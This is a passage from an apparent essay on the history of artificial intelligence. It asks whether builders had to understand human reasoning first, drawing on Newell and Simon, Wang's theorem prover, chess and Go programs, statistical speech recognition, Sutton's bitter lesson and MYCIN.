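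The text that a model writes is one candidate for the symbols. When a model works through a problem in writing, its earlier sentences stay in place and affect what it writes next. If it can also run the programs it writes, it is carrying out processes that its own expressions designate. Another possibility is that patterns inside the network function as symbols. Simon's later views leave room for this. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), he treated neurons and symbols as different levels at which to explain the same mind, and noted that biologists had worked out a theory of genetics without knowing about quarks. On this view, finding a network at the lower level does not rule out symbols at the higher one. But nobody could test the hypothesis unless its defenders said what would count as failing to find symbols.

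This dispute will not settle whether builders need a theory first. If language models are symbol systems, the hypothesis could still be true, but the engineers did not have to organise the symbols because training did. If the models are generally intelligent without being symbol systems, the hypothesis is false, but someone could still argue that their builders needed a theory of some other kind of reasoning.

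### Programs as experiments

Newell and Simon said that their hypothesis could be false and that only evidence could decide. AI researchers tested whether symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence by picking a task that seemed to require intelligence and trying to write a program that could do it. Psychologists tested whether symbol systems are necessary by trying to explain human thinking as the work of a symbol system. Newell and Simon also counted the lack of a serious competitor as evidence, as they had in 1958.

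Newell and Simon thought that psychological work helped programmers. They called hypotheses drawn from observing people "an important source" of ideas for programs, and said that many of the basic mechanisms of the General Problem Solver came from think-aloud protocols. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) recalled that in the summer of 1957 they extracted means-ends analysis from the protocol of a single person solving logic problems. In that case the psychology came first and the program followed from it. But Newell and Simon did not say that observing people was the only source of ideas for programs.

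They also learned a great deal by building programs, and they described each new one as an experiment. Programmers can look inside a program, so they can learn a lot from a few runs. If a theorem prover gets lost among too many possibilities, they can find the flaw by inspecting one copy, without building a hundred to show the failure statistically, and then try something else.

Some of the theory came well after the programs. The Logic Theorist of 1955 contained the beginnings of best-first search, a then unnamed method that always continues from the most promising position found so far. According to Newell and Simon, general theoretical discussions of such methods were hard to find until the middle or late 1960s, and several people seem to have reinvented the methods in the meantime. Even the idea of a symbol that designates something came from list processing, a way of organising memory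 in which one item holds the address of another. Researchers developed list processing to write intelligent programs.

In his history, Newell made the stronger claim that researchers discovered symbolic systems within AI and that psychology then imported them. Most experimental psychologists of the 1950s explained behaviour by links between stimuli and responses. If Newell is right, a central part of the theory of human reasoning came from the attempt to build reasoning machines, the reverse of what we would expect if understanding had to come first. But Newell warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history, and psychology did contribute ideas of its own. Simon noted that the psychologists Otto Selz and Karl Duncker had explored means-ends analysis in 1913 and 1945, before any program used it.

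Newell and Simon said from the start that they were building programs in order to understand. In 1955 Newell proposed a program that would learn to play good chess, and called this "the means to understanding more" about the mechanisms that very complicated problems require. The 1956 paper on the Logic Theorist announced a plan to understand complex systems by constructing many of them and studying the results. Simon (1993) still held this view decades later, writing in the summary of a talk that most of what people understood about machine intelligence came from building programs and examining how they performed. Researchers, he wrote, had then arrived at theories by noticing what the programs had in common. He worried that AI researchers were becoming too fond of proving theorems.

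### Simon's answer in 1983

The argument that understanding must come first starts from the idea that a machine does only what its builders tell it to do. Simon discussed this idea in a talk to a university business club in New York, which Staples (1983) reported in *Computer Intelligence*, an article for the magazine *Creative Computing*.

Simon gave AI two aims: to make computers more productive by having them assist human thinking wherever people think, and to simulate human thinking to understand it better. He used chess to show that a program can do well without simulating human thinking. The most powerful programs of the day typically looked at half a million to a million possibilities before making a move, while a person pondering a difficult position for fifteen or twenty minutes probably looks at no more than 100.

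He then considered whether computers can do only what people program them to do. "Literally, of course, that is true," he said. But a programmer can write a program that searches or learns, and Simon saw no reason to suppose that the programmer knows what it will learn, or which problems it will solve and how. The programmer may not even be able to solve those problems. Turing's reply to Lovelace had left open whether a builder must know the method in advance, and Simon answered that the builder need not.

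Simon's example was Bacon, a program that looks for scientific laws in data. Given the planets' distances from the sun and their orbital periods, it found Kepler's third law in about 59 seconds. The law is that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance. Given data on how pairs of bodies accelerate one another, Bacon introduced a new property, inertial mass, to account for the regularity it found.

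Bacon supports only part of Simon's answer. It shows that a program can find a law that nobody wrote into it. But its programmers chose the heuristics that guided its search and tested it mainly on discoveries scientists had already made, so they knew a good deal about how it would proceed. A program that had learned methods its programmers did not know would have been a better example.

Simon's answer is still incompatible with the claim that human reasoning must be understood first. If programmers need not know how a machine will solve a problem, they do not need a theory of the steps people take to solve it. They may well need to know something about how to make a machine learn, but Simon did not say how much.

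### Programs as theories of thinking

Some of Simon's other statements sound closer to the claim that understanding had to come first. When the psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein called the comparison between minds and computers a metaphor, he wrote to them to object. He said that he regarded "the programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories", and that they deserved to be called theories as much as the equations of physics do.

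He and his colleagues had already compared programs to physical equations in 1958, and he explained the comparison in his 1992 article. A program determines a computer's next state much as Newton's laws determine a planet's next position. This can be written as a difference equation, s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t)), where s(t) is the state at step t, x(t) is the input at that step, and f is the rule in the program. A psychologist who writes a program to simulate someone's thinking is proposing that the person's thoughts follow one another according to f.

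A program that accurately simulates a person solving a logic problem also solves the problem, whereas a program that calculates the orbit of Mars does not orbit anything. Simon pointed out that all information-processing theories of thinking can perform the tasks they explain. If he was right, anyone with a complete theory of this kind would already have a reasoning machine. That would not make the theory necessary, because there may be other ways to get such a machine. His letter also discussed only programs that simulate human thought.

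In the same article, Simon wrote that how people solve problems is "no great mystery", because psychologists know enough to write programs that solve them in much the same steps as people do. He was using the programs as evidence of how much psychologists already knew, to persuade readers that the science of the mind was not a dream of the future, though the remark taken alone could suggest that the knowledge had to come first. His argument depends on the close match with people, so a program that solved the same problems by other means would not have supported it.

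Newell and Simon also warned in their lecture against using brute force to make up for a program's ignorance. Studies of chess masters suggested that playing at their level might require about 50,000 stored patterns, which a player recognises instead of searching. Newell and Simon thought brute force had become a much less promising way to play good chess than it once seemed, but they added that nothing in the theory of the game ruled it out. They were predicting which method would work best, and they could not have made that concession if they had thought that understanding human players was indispensable.

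### Minsky's remark about theories

Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, remarked that "unless one has a theory, one cannot expect much help from a computer". He added an exception in brackets for cases in which the computer has a theory. This exception weakens the remark as support for the prerequisite claim, because it allows the machine to have a theory that its user lacks. Minsky also did not say that the theory had to be about people.

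Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, also called it a "superstition" that nobody can write a program without an extremely clear idea of what it should do and how. One of his examples was a method of finding square roots that he attributed to Newton. It starts with a guess R for the square root of X, then repeatedly replaces R with the average of R and X/R. If X is 2 and the first guess is 1, the next guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. Every step is clear, but proving that the steps must lead to the right answer takes some mathematics. Until someone has proved this, Minsky wrote, the program expresses a useful but poorly understood idea.

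He expected this to become much more common as programs grew. Several programmers might improve a program by adding separate pieces of advice, without any of them understanding the whole. He wrote that a programmer in that position "begins to hope instead of know" and watches the program as if it were an unpredictable individual.

Minsky thought that builders usually need some knowledge. In his survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, which he finished in 1960, he agreed with the Dartmouth proposal that a machine can look for an answer by trying every possibility. But searching every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices, so the builder has to use whatever is known in advance to guide the search. That knowledge can be incomplete, and it can be about checkers rather than the people who play it.

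### What other researchers took from people

According to Newell's history, researchers had disagreed from the beginning about whether to simulate human intelligence or to analyse each task as an engineer would. Most of those who preferred simulation thought casual observation and introspection were enough. They used people as a source of good ideas and did not try to get the details right. Only a few, usually with an interest in psychology, thought researchers should examine experimental data, as Newell and Simon had done.

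Newell wrote that the dispute never seemed to cause a crisis or a change of direction in the field. Researchers found the approach that suited them and stayed with it, with little understanding of how the others worked. If builders had needed a detailed theory of human reasoning, the many who ignored data on human reasoning should have fallen behind the few who used it, but Newell didn't report that they had. He also noticed that from the 1970s more researchers were using think-aloud protocols to design their programs, even when they had no interest in psychology. Presumably they found the protocols useful.

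Newell also described how AI researchers had defended the Logic Theorist after Wang's theorem prover outperformed it. Wang wanted programmers to make better use of mathematical logic. The defenders replied that they wanted to find out how people would solve such problems, in effect denying that they sought the best possible analysis of the task. Their reply makes sense if the aim was to build a machine that reasons as people do. It would have been odd if they thought machines could prove theorems only by human methods, since Wang had just shown otherwise.

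### One large theory or several smaller ones

After *Human Problem Solving*, Newell and Simon each worked increasingly with other colleagues. Simon wrote in his memoir that there had been no rift and that they had made "different bets" about which research would be most productive.

Newell came to think that psychologists already had enough data to work out much of the mind's basic structure, but that they needed broad theories to make sense of the data. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he called for theories that would each cover many kinds of thinking, and offered a program called Soar as a candidate.

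Soar stores its knowledge as if-then rules and, like the General Problem Solver, works on problems by searching problem spaces. At each step, it looks for operations it can carry out. If it finds none, or more than one, it reaches an impasse, creates a subgoal of resolving it, and moves to another problem space to do so. It then stores the result as a new rule that it can use in similar situations. Newell's group called this chunking and made it Soar's only way of learning. They found that chunking fitted a well-known regularity in human practice, T = aN⁻ᵇ, where T is the time a task takes, N is the number of times the person has done it, and a and b are positive constants.

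Simon preferred what he called "models of middle range", each covering one kind of thinking. Examples were the General Problem Solver; EPAM, which simulated how people learn verbal material; and ISAAC, which read physics problems in English, built an internal representation of the situation and worked out the equations. He nevertheless admired Newell's project, and in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) he described Newell's book as "a powerful agenda" for advancing the understanding of intelligent systems.

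The two men therefore disagreed about how much of the mind a single theory should try to explain, but not about whether builders should wait for a finished theory. Newell argued that many unified theories would have to come before a correct one, and he and his colleagues kept extending Soar in the meantime.

### Which versions did they hold?

Neither Newell nor Simon thought human reasoning had to be understood before machines could be built to reason. Simon's 1983 answer rules that view out, and in 1976 both men accepted that brute force might in principle produce good chess. Newell's history is less direct evidence of his own opinion. In it he described the engineering approach without saying whether it could succeed alone, but he did not treat it as a mistake.

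They did not hold the ceiling version either, in which machines can reason only as far as psychologists understand reasoning. At the end of their lecture, they said that two resources would determine how fast AI progressed over the next quarter of a century: computing power and, probably more important, the number of talented young computer scientists who entered the field. If they had held the ceiling version, they would have had to include progress in psychology.

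Both held the strategy version. Newell wrote that human intelligence was clearly meant to be "both guide and goad" to people engineering intelligent systems, and he devoted the last decade of his career to a program that was also a theory of the human mind. Simon also recommended learning from people, but his two aims left more room for useful machines that worked in other ways.

They also held something close to the likeness version. They thought a program that reasons as a person does is a theory of how that person reasons, so anyone who wrote one was proposing such a theory. But the theory did not have to be finished, or even correct, before the programming began, because they expected to improve it by comparing the program with people. They were thinking of programs that somebody writes, and nothing in Simon's 1983 answer excludes the possibility that a machine might learn to reason as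 people do without anyone having written down the steps.

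## Did programs that ignored human methods do worse?

Newell and Simon advised program builders to learn from people. One way to test that advice is to compare how well programs modelled on human thinking and programs that ignored it do the same task. Researchers have built both kinds for logic, chess, Go and language, though the two seldom had the same computing power.

### Wang's theorem prover

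In the summer of 1958, the logician Hao Wang wrote three programs for an IBM 704 computer. Wang (1960) reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* that the first program proved all of the roughly 220 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia Mathematica* in about 37 minutes. The machine spent most of that time reading punched cards and printing, and the proving took less than three minutes.

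These theorems included the 52 that Newell and colleagues had given the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of them. Wang's program proved all 52 in under five minutes. It proved Theorem 2.45 in about three seconds, while the Logic Theorist took twelve minutes. It also proved Theorem 2.31 in about six seconds, where the Logic Theorist had reported failure after 23 minutes.

The Logic Theorist had to search through axioms and earlier theorems for one that would lead to the goal, and most did not. Wang avoided that search by rewriting the problem as statements such as A, B → C, D, which means that if A and B are both true, at least one of C and D is true. Each logical connective has one rule for removing it from the left side of the arrow and another for removing it from the right. The program keeps removing the leftmost connective until only letters remain.

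Theorem 2.45 is ~(P∨Q) ⊃ ~P. In words, if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. With an arrow in place of the ⊃, the program can work backwards from it in three lines:

| Line | Statement | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ~(P∨Q) → ~P | |
| 1 | → ~P, P∨Q | Moved P∨Q to the right and dropped its "not" |
| 2 | P → P∨Q | Moved P to the left and dropped its "not" |
| 3 | P → P, Q | Replaced the "or" with a comma |

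Line 3 has P on both sides, so it is true whatever P and Q stand for. Each line is true exactly when the one before it is, so the theorem is true as well.

Some rules produce two new lines, and the program has to check both. If it reaches a line that contains only letters, none of which appears on both sides, it has found a case in which the original statement is false. The program always stops, and it never has to guess which step to try next.

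Wang took the method from work on formal proof by Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen. In the kind of proof they studied, no step is more complex than the conclusion, so working backwards always ends for theorems of this sort. Wang could use this fact about logic without any data on how people prove theorems.

Wang was scathing about the Logic Theorist. Its designers had defended heuristics by citing an exhaustive method that would take thousands of years to prove Theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had picked a particularly inefficient one. His own method proved it in less than a quarter of a second of computing time. He wrote that they had taken a butcher's knife to a chicken and "failed even to kill the chicken". He thought anyone who wanted a machine to prove theorems had to study mathematical logic.

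The two programs ran on different machines. The IBM 704 was only a few times faster than RAND's JOHNNIAC, so the hardware cannot account for most of the difference between twelve minutes and three seconds.

Defenders of the Logic Theorist replied that Newell and colleagues had meant it to explain how people discover answers, not to prove theorems quickly. They added that Wang had made the task easier by switching to a simpler logical system. His program proved every theorem from scratch, so it could not build on earlier results as mathematicians do. And because his method always ended, he never had to work out when to abandon an approach.

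The first part of this reply is fair, but it defends the Logic Theorist as psychology and concedes that Wang had the better way to prove theorems. The rest identifies a real limit of Wang's method, which can need as many as 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 lines to prove a theorem with k connectives. The proof of one theorem with 13 connectives had about 16,000 lines and took the machine nearly half an hour without printing. Harder mathematics would need some way to reduce the search.

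Wang's other two programs had mixed results. One dealt with the next part of *Principia*, where theorems contain the words "all" and "some". No mechanical procedure can settle every statement of that kind, but the program proved about 85% of more than 150 theorems in about an hour. Cook (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, credited Wang with over 100 theorems in this part of logic. Wang was surprised to find that all the book's theorems in this part belonged to a simple class that a mechanical procedure can settle.

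Wang's remaining program had to generate statements and pick out the interesting theorems. It tested about 14,000 statements an hour and stored about 1,000 theorems, far too many to be useful, because its tests for triviality were too crude. Wang's success with his other programs had depended on an exact test for a right answer. Logic does not define what makes a theorem interesting, and Wang had no account of how mathematicians routinely make that choice.

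Later theorem provers mostly followed Wang in starting from logic. In 1956 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would prove a new mathematical theorem and beat the world chess champion. Beeson observed in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that it took forty years. In 1996 EQP, a program William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture that three short equations are enough to define a kind of algebra used in logic. The run lasted eight days and produced a fifteen-line proof. The logician Alfred Tarski had studied the problem without solving it.

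EQP is evidence that a machine can find a proof people have missed without imitating them. It is weaker evidence against the ceiling version of the claim, because people also substitute equal expressions for one another and understand that method perfectly well, even though EQP used it on a scale no person could match.

### Chess by search

In chess, unlike in simple logic, no practical procedure settles every question. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means examining about 30⁴, or 810,000, positions. That was far too many for the computers of the 1950s.

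Newell, Shaw and Simon's 1958 chess program, NSS, searched selectively. It worked from goals that human players have, such as keeping the king safe or controlling the centre, and considered only moves that served them. According to the IEEE Computer Society's biographical entry *Herbert A. Simon*, both NSS and the later MATER modelled people's highly selective search, whereas stronger programs used massive computing power to make up for gaps in their chess knowledge.

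In the talk Staples reported, Simon said that neither amateurs nor experts examine more than about 100 branches, but a grandmaster "looks at only the right branches". A program that could do the same would need very little computing power. But since grandmasters cannot say how they recognise good moves, programmers could not learn the method by asking them.

Other programmers found a way to ignore moves without knowing which ones a grandmaster would ignore. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees an even game. It then examines a second move and finds that the opponent could reply by capturing its queen. It can reject the second move at once, because the opponent needs only one good reply. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result. With b legal moves in each position and a search d half-moves deep, it can reduce the number of final positions from bᵈ to about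 2bᵈᐟ² if the program tries the best moves first. For 30 moves and a depth of eight, the number falls from about 656 billion to 1.6 million. Later programs shared this shortcut with the human-modelled NSS, which had an early form of it.

Selective programs, which considered only the more plausible moves, were competitive for a while. The survey *Computer Chess and Search* describes one of them, Mac Hack Six, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1967, as clearly better than all earlier chess programs and most casual players. It also had better ways to order moves and judge positions. But around the same time, a Soviet program that examined every legal move to a fixed depth won a match by telegraph against a selective American program. The Soviet group later wrote Kaissa, which became the first world computer chess champion in 1974. In 1973, David Slate and Larry Atkin of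 Northwestern University replaced their own selective program with one that searched every move, and the new program was simpler and stronger.

Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion and an electrical engineer, made one of the most determined attempts to model a chess master. He spent years on a program called Pioneer that was meant to choose moves as he did. His group reported that it had solved some difficult composed positions, but it never played a complete game. Botvinnik had poor computers, but he also had plenty of time and expert knowledge of his own thinking, and he still could not turn that knowledge into a working chess program.

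In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, gave Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's as two positions a second.

Deep Blue nevertheless contained a lot of human knowledge. Its designers tried to give its 480 chess chips every feature that chess books use to judge a position, and added others to correct known weaknesses of computers. They considered this more important than the chips' speed. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, reported that the team changed the weights of these features between games of the 1997 match.

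People had to think hard to find out which features matter, but their findings were about chess. A rook is worth more on a column with no pawns because of the way rooks move, whether or not a player has noticed it. The designers took advice about good positions from books and grandmasters, but they did not need to know how a grandmaster decides which moves to think about.

The match showed that people could build a program that played at the highest level without a theory of how players think. We can't tell from it how well a program modelled on human thinking would have done with the same resources, because nobody built one that ran on hundreds of special chips.

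### Go with and without human games

The method that worked in chess did not work in Go, in which two players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. A player often has more than 200 legal moves, and it is hard to write down what makes a position good. For decades programmers built patterns and proverbs from human play into their programs, which remained far below professional level.

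DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), researchers first trained the early versions to imitate the moves in 100,000 games by strong amateurs. They then had the program play against itself and improve by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, skipped the human games. It started with a neural network whose moves were random, and learned as follows:

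1. For each position, the network gives every move a probability, p, and estimates the result of the game as a number v between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).
2. A search program uses these numbers to look ahead, concentrating on promising moves. The share of the search that goes to each move, π, is usually a better guide than p.
3. The program chooses moves according to π, playing both sides until the game ends. The result, z, is +1 or −1.
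4. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, where the sum is over all the moves. The first term is small when the network predicted the winner correctly, and the second is small when it gave high probabilities to the moves that the search preferred. The program then plays more games with the improved network.

The search thus corrects the network, which improves the next search. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. According to Quanta Magazine, the program rediscovered many standard elements of Go strategy and found new ones.

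The score exaggerates the disadvantage of learning from people, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than the program it beat. Its researchers made a more useful comparison by training a network of the same design to predict the moves in human experts' games. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-trained one but played worse, and the self-trained program overtook it within the first day of training. The researchers suggested that AlphaGo Zero might have learned a different kind of strategy from human players'.

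The version that imitated people had examples of human choices but no theory of how people made them. The comparison therefore shows that human examples were unnecessary and in the end a handicap, but not that a good theory of how Go players think would have been useless. Still, the success of a program built with neither is hard to reconcile with the claim that understanding must come first. It is also hard to argue that the designers had a theory without realising it, because the version without human examples began with random moves.

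The program did have one great advantage, because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. It could play millions of games and get a reliable result from each. A program learning to write persuasive letters cannot check its attempts this way, since no such rules determine whether a letter is persuasive.

DeepMind applied the same method to chess in a later version of the program, AlphaZero. It beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, while examining about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million. Newell and Simon had been right that good judgement could replace much of the search, but they expected to get that judgement from studying players, whereas AlphaZero got it from practice. In 2023 Stockfish's developers removed its last hand-written rules for judging positions because they had found that a neural network did better.

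### Speech and translation

Transcribing speech and translating sentences involve less reasoning than proving theorems, so they are a less direct test. But they are a good test of whether theory helps, because linguists had developed detailed accounts of human language and many builders of early systems tried to use them.

According to Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, linguists in the 1960s and 1970s described language as a series of levels, from sounds through words to sentences and texts, and programmers used this as a plan. To translate a sentence, a program would analyse the forms of the words, then the grammar, then the meaning, and express the result in logic. It would then construct a sentence in the other language from the logical version. Writing down all the necessary knowledge took enormous effort, and people learned little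 about how human translators work from the simplified systems they managed to build.

A typical tool of this period was the context-free grammar, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1950s. It is a set of rules for building larger units from smaller ones, such as "a sentence can consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". Such rules work well for programming languages, but a manageable number of them can't capture how people speak.

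Speech recognition was harder still, because speakers differ and each sound changes the ones next to it. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers turned to probability. Given a recording A, a statistical system looks for the words W that maximize P(A | W) × P(W). The first factor is the probability of the recording if someone said those words, and the second is the probability that anyone would say them. "The mail has arrived" and "the male has arrived" sound the same, so only the second factor distinguishes them.

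The part of the system that calculated P(W) was already called a language model. It estimated the probability of a word from the few words before it. For example, the probability of "arrived" after "mail has" is the number of times "mail has arrived" occurs in a large collection of text, divided by the number of times "mail has" occurs. Popescu-Belis found it difficult to see any analogy between this method and human linguistic ability. But from the 1990s, such models outperformed systems based on linguistic rules.

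Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech research, reportedly said in the 1980s, "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." He was joking, and he later titled an article *Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists*, but researchers did change their methods. *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (2026) measured the influence of algorithms by how they appeared together in research papers on language processing. It found that context-free grammar ranked in the top ten from 1979 to 1998, and that the field's shift from rules to statistics was especially marked between 2003 and 2007. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) describes the role of linguistic theory in building current models as "little or absent".

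Neural networks took the change further. Since 2017 most language systems have used a design called the transformer, which represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts that list based on the other words. Popescu-Belis saw little resemblance between these systems and the brain beyond simple units joined by connections. Children also learn from conversation and hear at most a few thousand words a day, while the largest models train on as much text as the greatest public libraries hold. He thought that engineers had arrived at these systems through a lot of trial and error, rather like evolution, and that the systems had not substantially deepened understanding of how people process language.

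Statistical speech recognisers still used some linguistics. They divided speech into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and relied on pronunciation dictionaries that people had compiled. But much of linguistics described the grammar that an ideal speaker knows, and it was not mainly a theory of what goes on in someone's head from moment to moment. So the decline of grammatical rules shows that builders could do without the best available theory of language, but it is weaker evidence about whether a good theory of how humans process language would have helped them.

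### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, argued from cases like these in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use growing computing power are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount of computing power.

His argument starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan a project as if their computing power were fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add what they know. This works in the short term and is satisfying. But over a somewhat longer period computers become much more powerful, and the added knowledge often makes a program too complicated to benefit. Progress stalls until somebody tries a simpler method with far more computation. Researchers could in principle pursue both approaches,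 but each takes time away from the other.

Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In vision, early researchers wrote programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, and later neural networks did much better with almost none of that built in. He concluded that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run. He also recalled that many chess researchers responded to Deep Blue's victory by saying that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people play chess.

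The pattern is real, but Sutton's account of the cases simplifies the history. He wrote that statistical methods won a speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s. The system that met the programme's targets, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, searched a large network of possible utterances, but people had supplied the grammar and pronunciations used to build it. Deep Blue also drew on human knowledge, winning with features from chess books.

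Sutton also left out programs that ignored human knowledge and failed. In the late 1950s Richard Friedberg of IBM tried to make a machine learn to write small programs by trial and error. It began with 64 random instructions, and whenever a program worked, each of its instructions became more likely to appear again. The machine solved some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Rewarding instructions individually made little sense because only a group of them could do anything useful. Friedberg's group had real success only when they broke a problem into parts and solved them in order. More computing power would not have fixed that learning method, so the bitter lesson holds only for methods already good enough to improve with scale.

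The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week. His *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019) argued that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. Image-recognition networks succeed partly because their designers built in the ability to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Engineers also choose a network for each problem and assemble the data to train it. Brooks thought researchers should count everything a solution requires, including this human effort.

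Sutton had mentioned the built-in treatment of images himself, so the two men agree about some of the facts. What matters for the prerequisite claim is the kind of knowledge that people put into the successful systems:

| System | What people supplied | What the system worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's prover | Rules of logic in a form that suits working backwards | Proofs |
| Deep Blue | Rules of chess, a search method, features of good positions, opening moves | The consequences of possible moves |
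| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of Go, a search method, a network suited to a grid, the symmetries of the board | Which moves to consider and how good a position is |
| Statistical speech recognisers | Phonemes, pronunciations, recordings, text | Probabilities of sounds and word sequences |
| Language models | A network design, a training method, an enormous amount of text | How to continue a text |

None of the systems in the table needed a description of the steps a person takes to solve a problem. Most of the entries in the middle column are knowledge of the task or of how to search and learn. The design of image networks draws partly on studies of how animals see, but those studies fall far short of a theory of reasoning. The text and recordings come from people, but they are examples of what people do, without an explanation of how they do it.

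This is strong evidence against the necessity version. Wang's prover works from a given statement through intermediate steps to a conclusion and can handle new theorems, so it reasons in the sense defined at the start. Wang could build it from a theory of valid inference without needing a theory of how people infer. If simple logic is too narrow to count, then the Logic Theorist should not count either. Chess and Go programs improved over a long period with little contribution from psychologists after the 1950s, which is also good evidence against the ceiling version.

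The advice that studying people is the best route is harder to assess, because a fair test would give both sides similar resources. Wang's comparison comes close, and the human-modelled program lost badly, though its designers had not been trying to win. In Go, the two networks had the same design, but the human side of the comparison was recorded games. In chess and language, the more successful systems also had far more computing power, data or both. Sutton would reply that a method that can use such resources is better than one that can't. That is a sound reason for a builder to prefer search and learning while computation keeps getting cheaper. It gives less guidance on problems where computation is scarce or where nobody can tell the machine when it has succeeded.

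On Sutton's view, builders still need a theory of learning. He wanted them to build in methods of discovery and leave the discoveries to the machine. He complained that building in what people have already discovered makes it harder to see how discovery works.

Language models are an awkward case for Sutton. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation, but said that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He thought they learn to imitate what people say, but have no goals in the world and no way to find out from experience whether they were right. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson.

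The two Go networks partly support Sutton's worry about imitation, since the one that imitated people better played worse. Go suits his argument, though, because its rules supply an exact score. Engineers have also used reinforcement learning to take language models beyond imitation on tasks where they can score the answers. Even if Sutton is right, his objection does not support the view that human reasoning must be understood first. He thinks that language models depend too much on people, but the models learn from a record of human thought, and the engineers who trained them on it did not have to know how anyone had produced it.

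## Where has knowledge of human thinking helped, and where did it run out?

Expert systems were the most direct attempt to build machines out of what people can say about their own thinking. An expert system is a program that follows rules engineers write based on what specialists say they know. Researchers began building them in the 1960s, and companies invested heavily in them in the 1980s. They are a good test of the advice to study people because their builders had cooperative specialists, narrow subjects and plenty of time.

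One of the best known was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University wrote in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and, later, meningitis. It held its medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. Under one rule, if bacteria from a patient's blood are rod-shaped, do not hold a standard laboratory stain, grow without oxygen and probably entered the body through the gut, they are probably *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.9.

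The specialist who supplied a rule also gave it a number for how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion once they knew the conditions held. If P(h) is the probability of the conclusion beforehand and P(h | e) is its probability given the evidence, the number is roughly (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)). For example, if a doctor's confidence rises from 0.2 to 0.92, it has covered nine-tenths of the distance to certainty, so the number is 0.9. When two rules with numbers a and b supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as a + b − ab. Two weak rules of 0.1 each came to 0.19, just short of the 0.2 that MYCIN required to pursue a possibility.

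MYCIN worked backwards from the question of which organisms to treat. It looked up the rules that could identify an organism and checked their conditions. If other rules could settle a condition, it checked those rules. Otherwise, it prompted the doctor for the answer. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions.

### Getting rules out of specialists

The rules came from long conversations between a specialist and an engineer, who had to learn enough medicine to ask sensible questions. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's 1984 book about the project, describes the routine they settled into once they had agreed on the basic concepts:

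1. The specialist tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer makes the changes.
3. The engineer runs the program on old cases.
4. If an old case now goes wrong, the two discuss it and return to step 1.
5. The specialist tries new cases until a problem appears.
6. If a substantial number of new cases cause no problems, they stop. Otherwise they return to step 1.

Specialists inspected MYCIN's reasoning to find medical mistakes. This resembles Newell and Simon's cycle, except that Newell and Simon were trying to match a person's steps, while nobody required MYCIN to consider things in the order a doctor would.

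MYCIN performed impressively in a blind test described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a doctor in training and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same case summaries. The human prescribers had no time limit and could consult any textbooks they liked. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged every prescription without knowing who had written it, or that one prescriber was a computer.

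| Prescriber | "Acceptable" judgements, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the prescription, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
| Average of the five Stanford specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Doctor in training | 36 (45%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

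Ten cases are too few to rank MYCIN above the best specialist, who was only two judgements behind. The test also covered only the choice of drugs, after people had examined the patients and written the summaries. But the test is good evidence that MYCIN could choose drugs about as well as specialists, using what specialists had told its builders.

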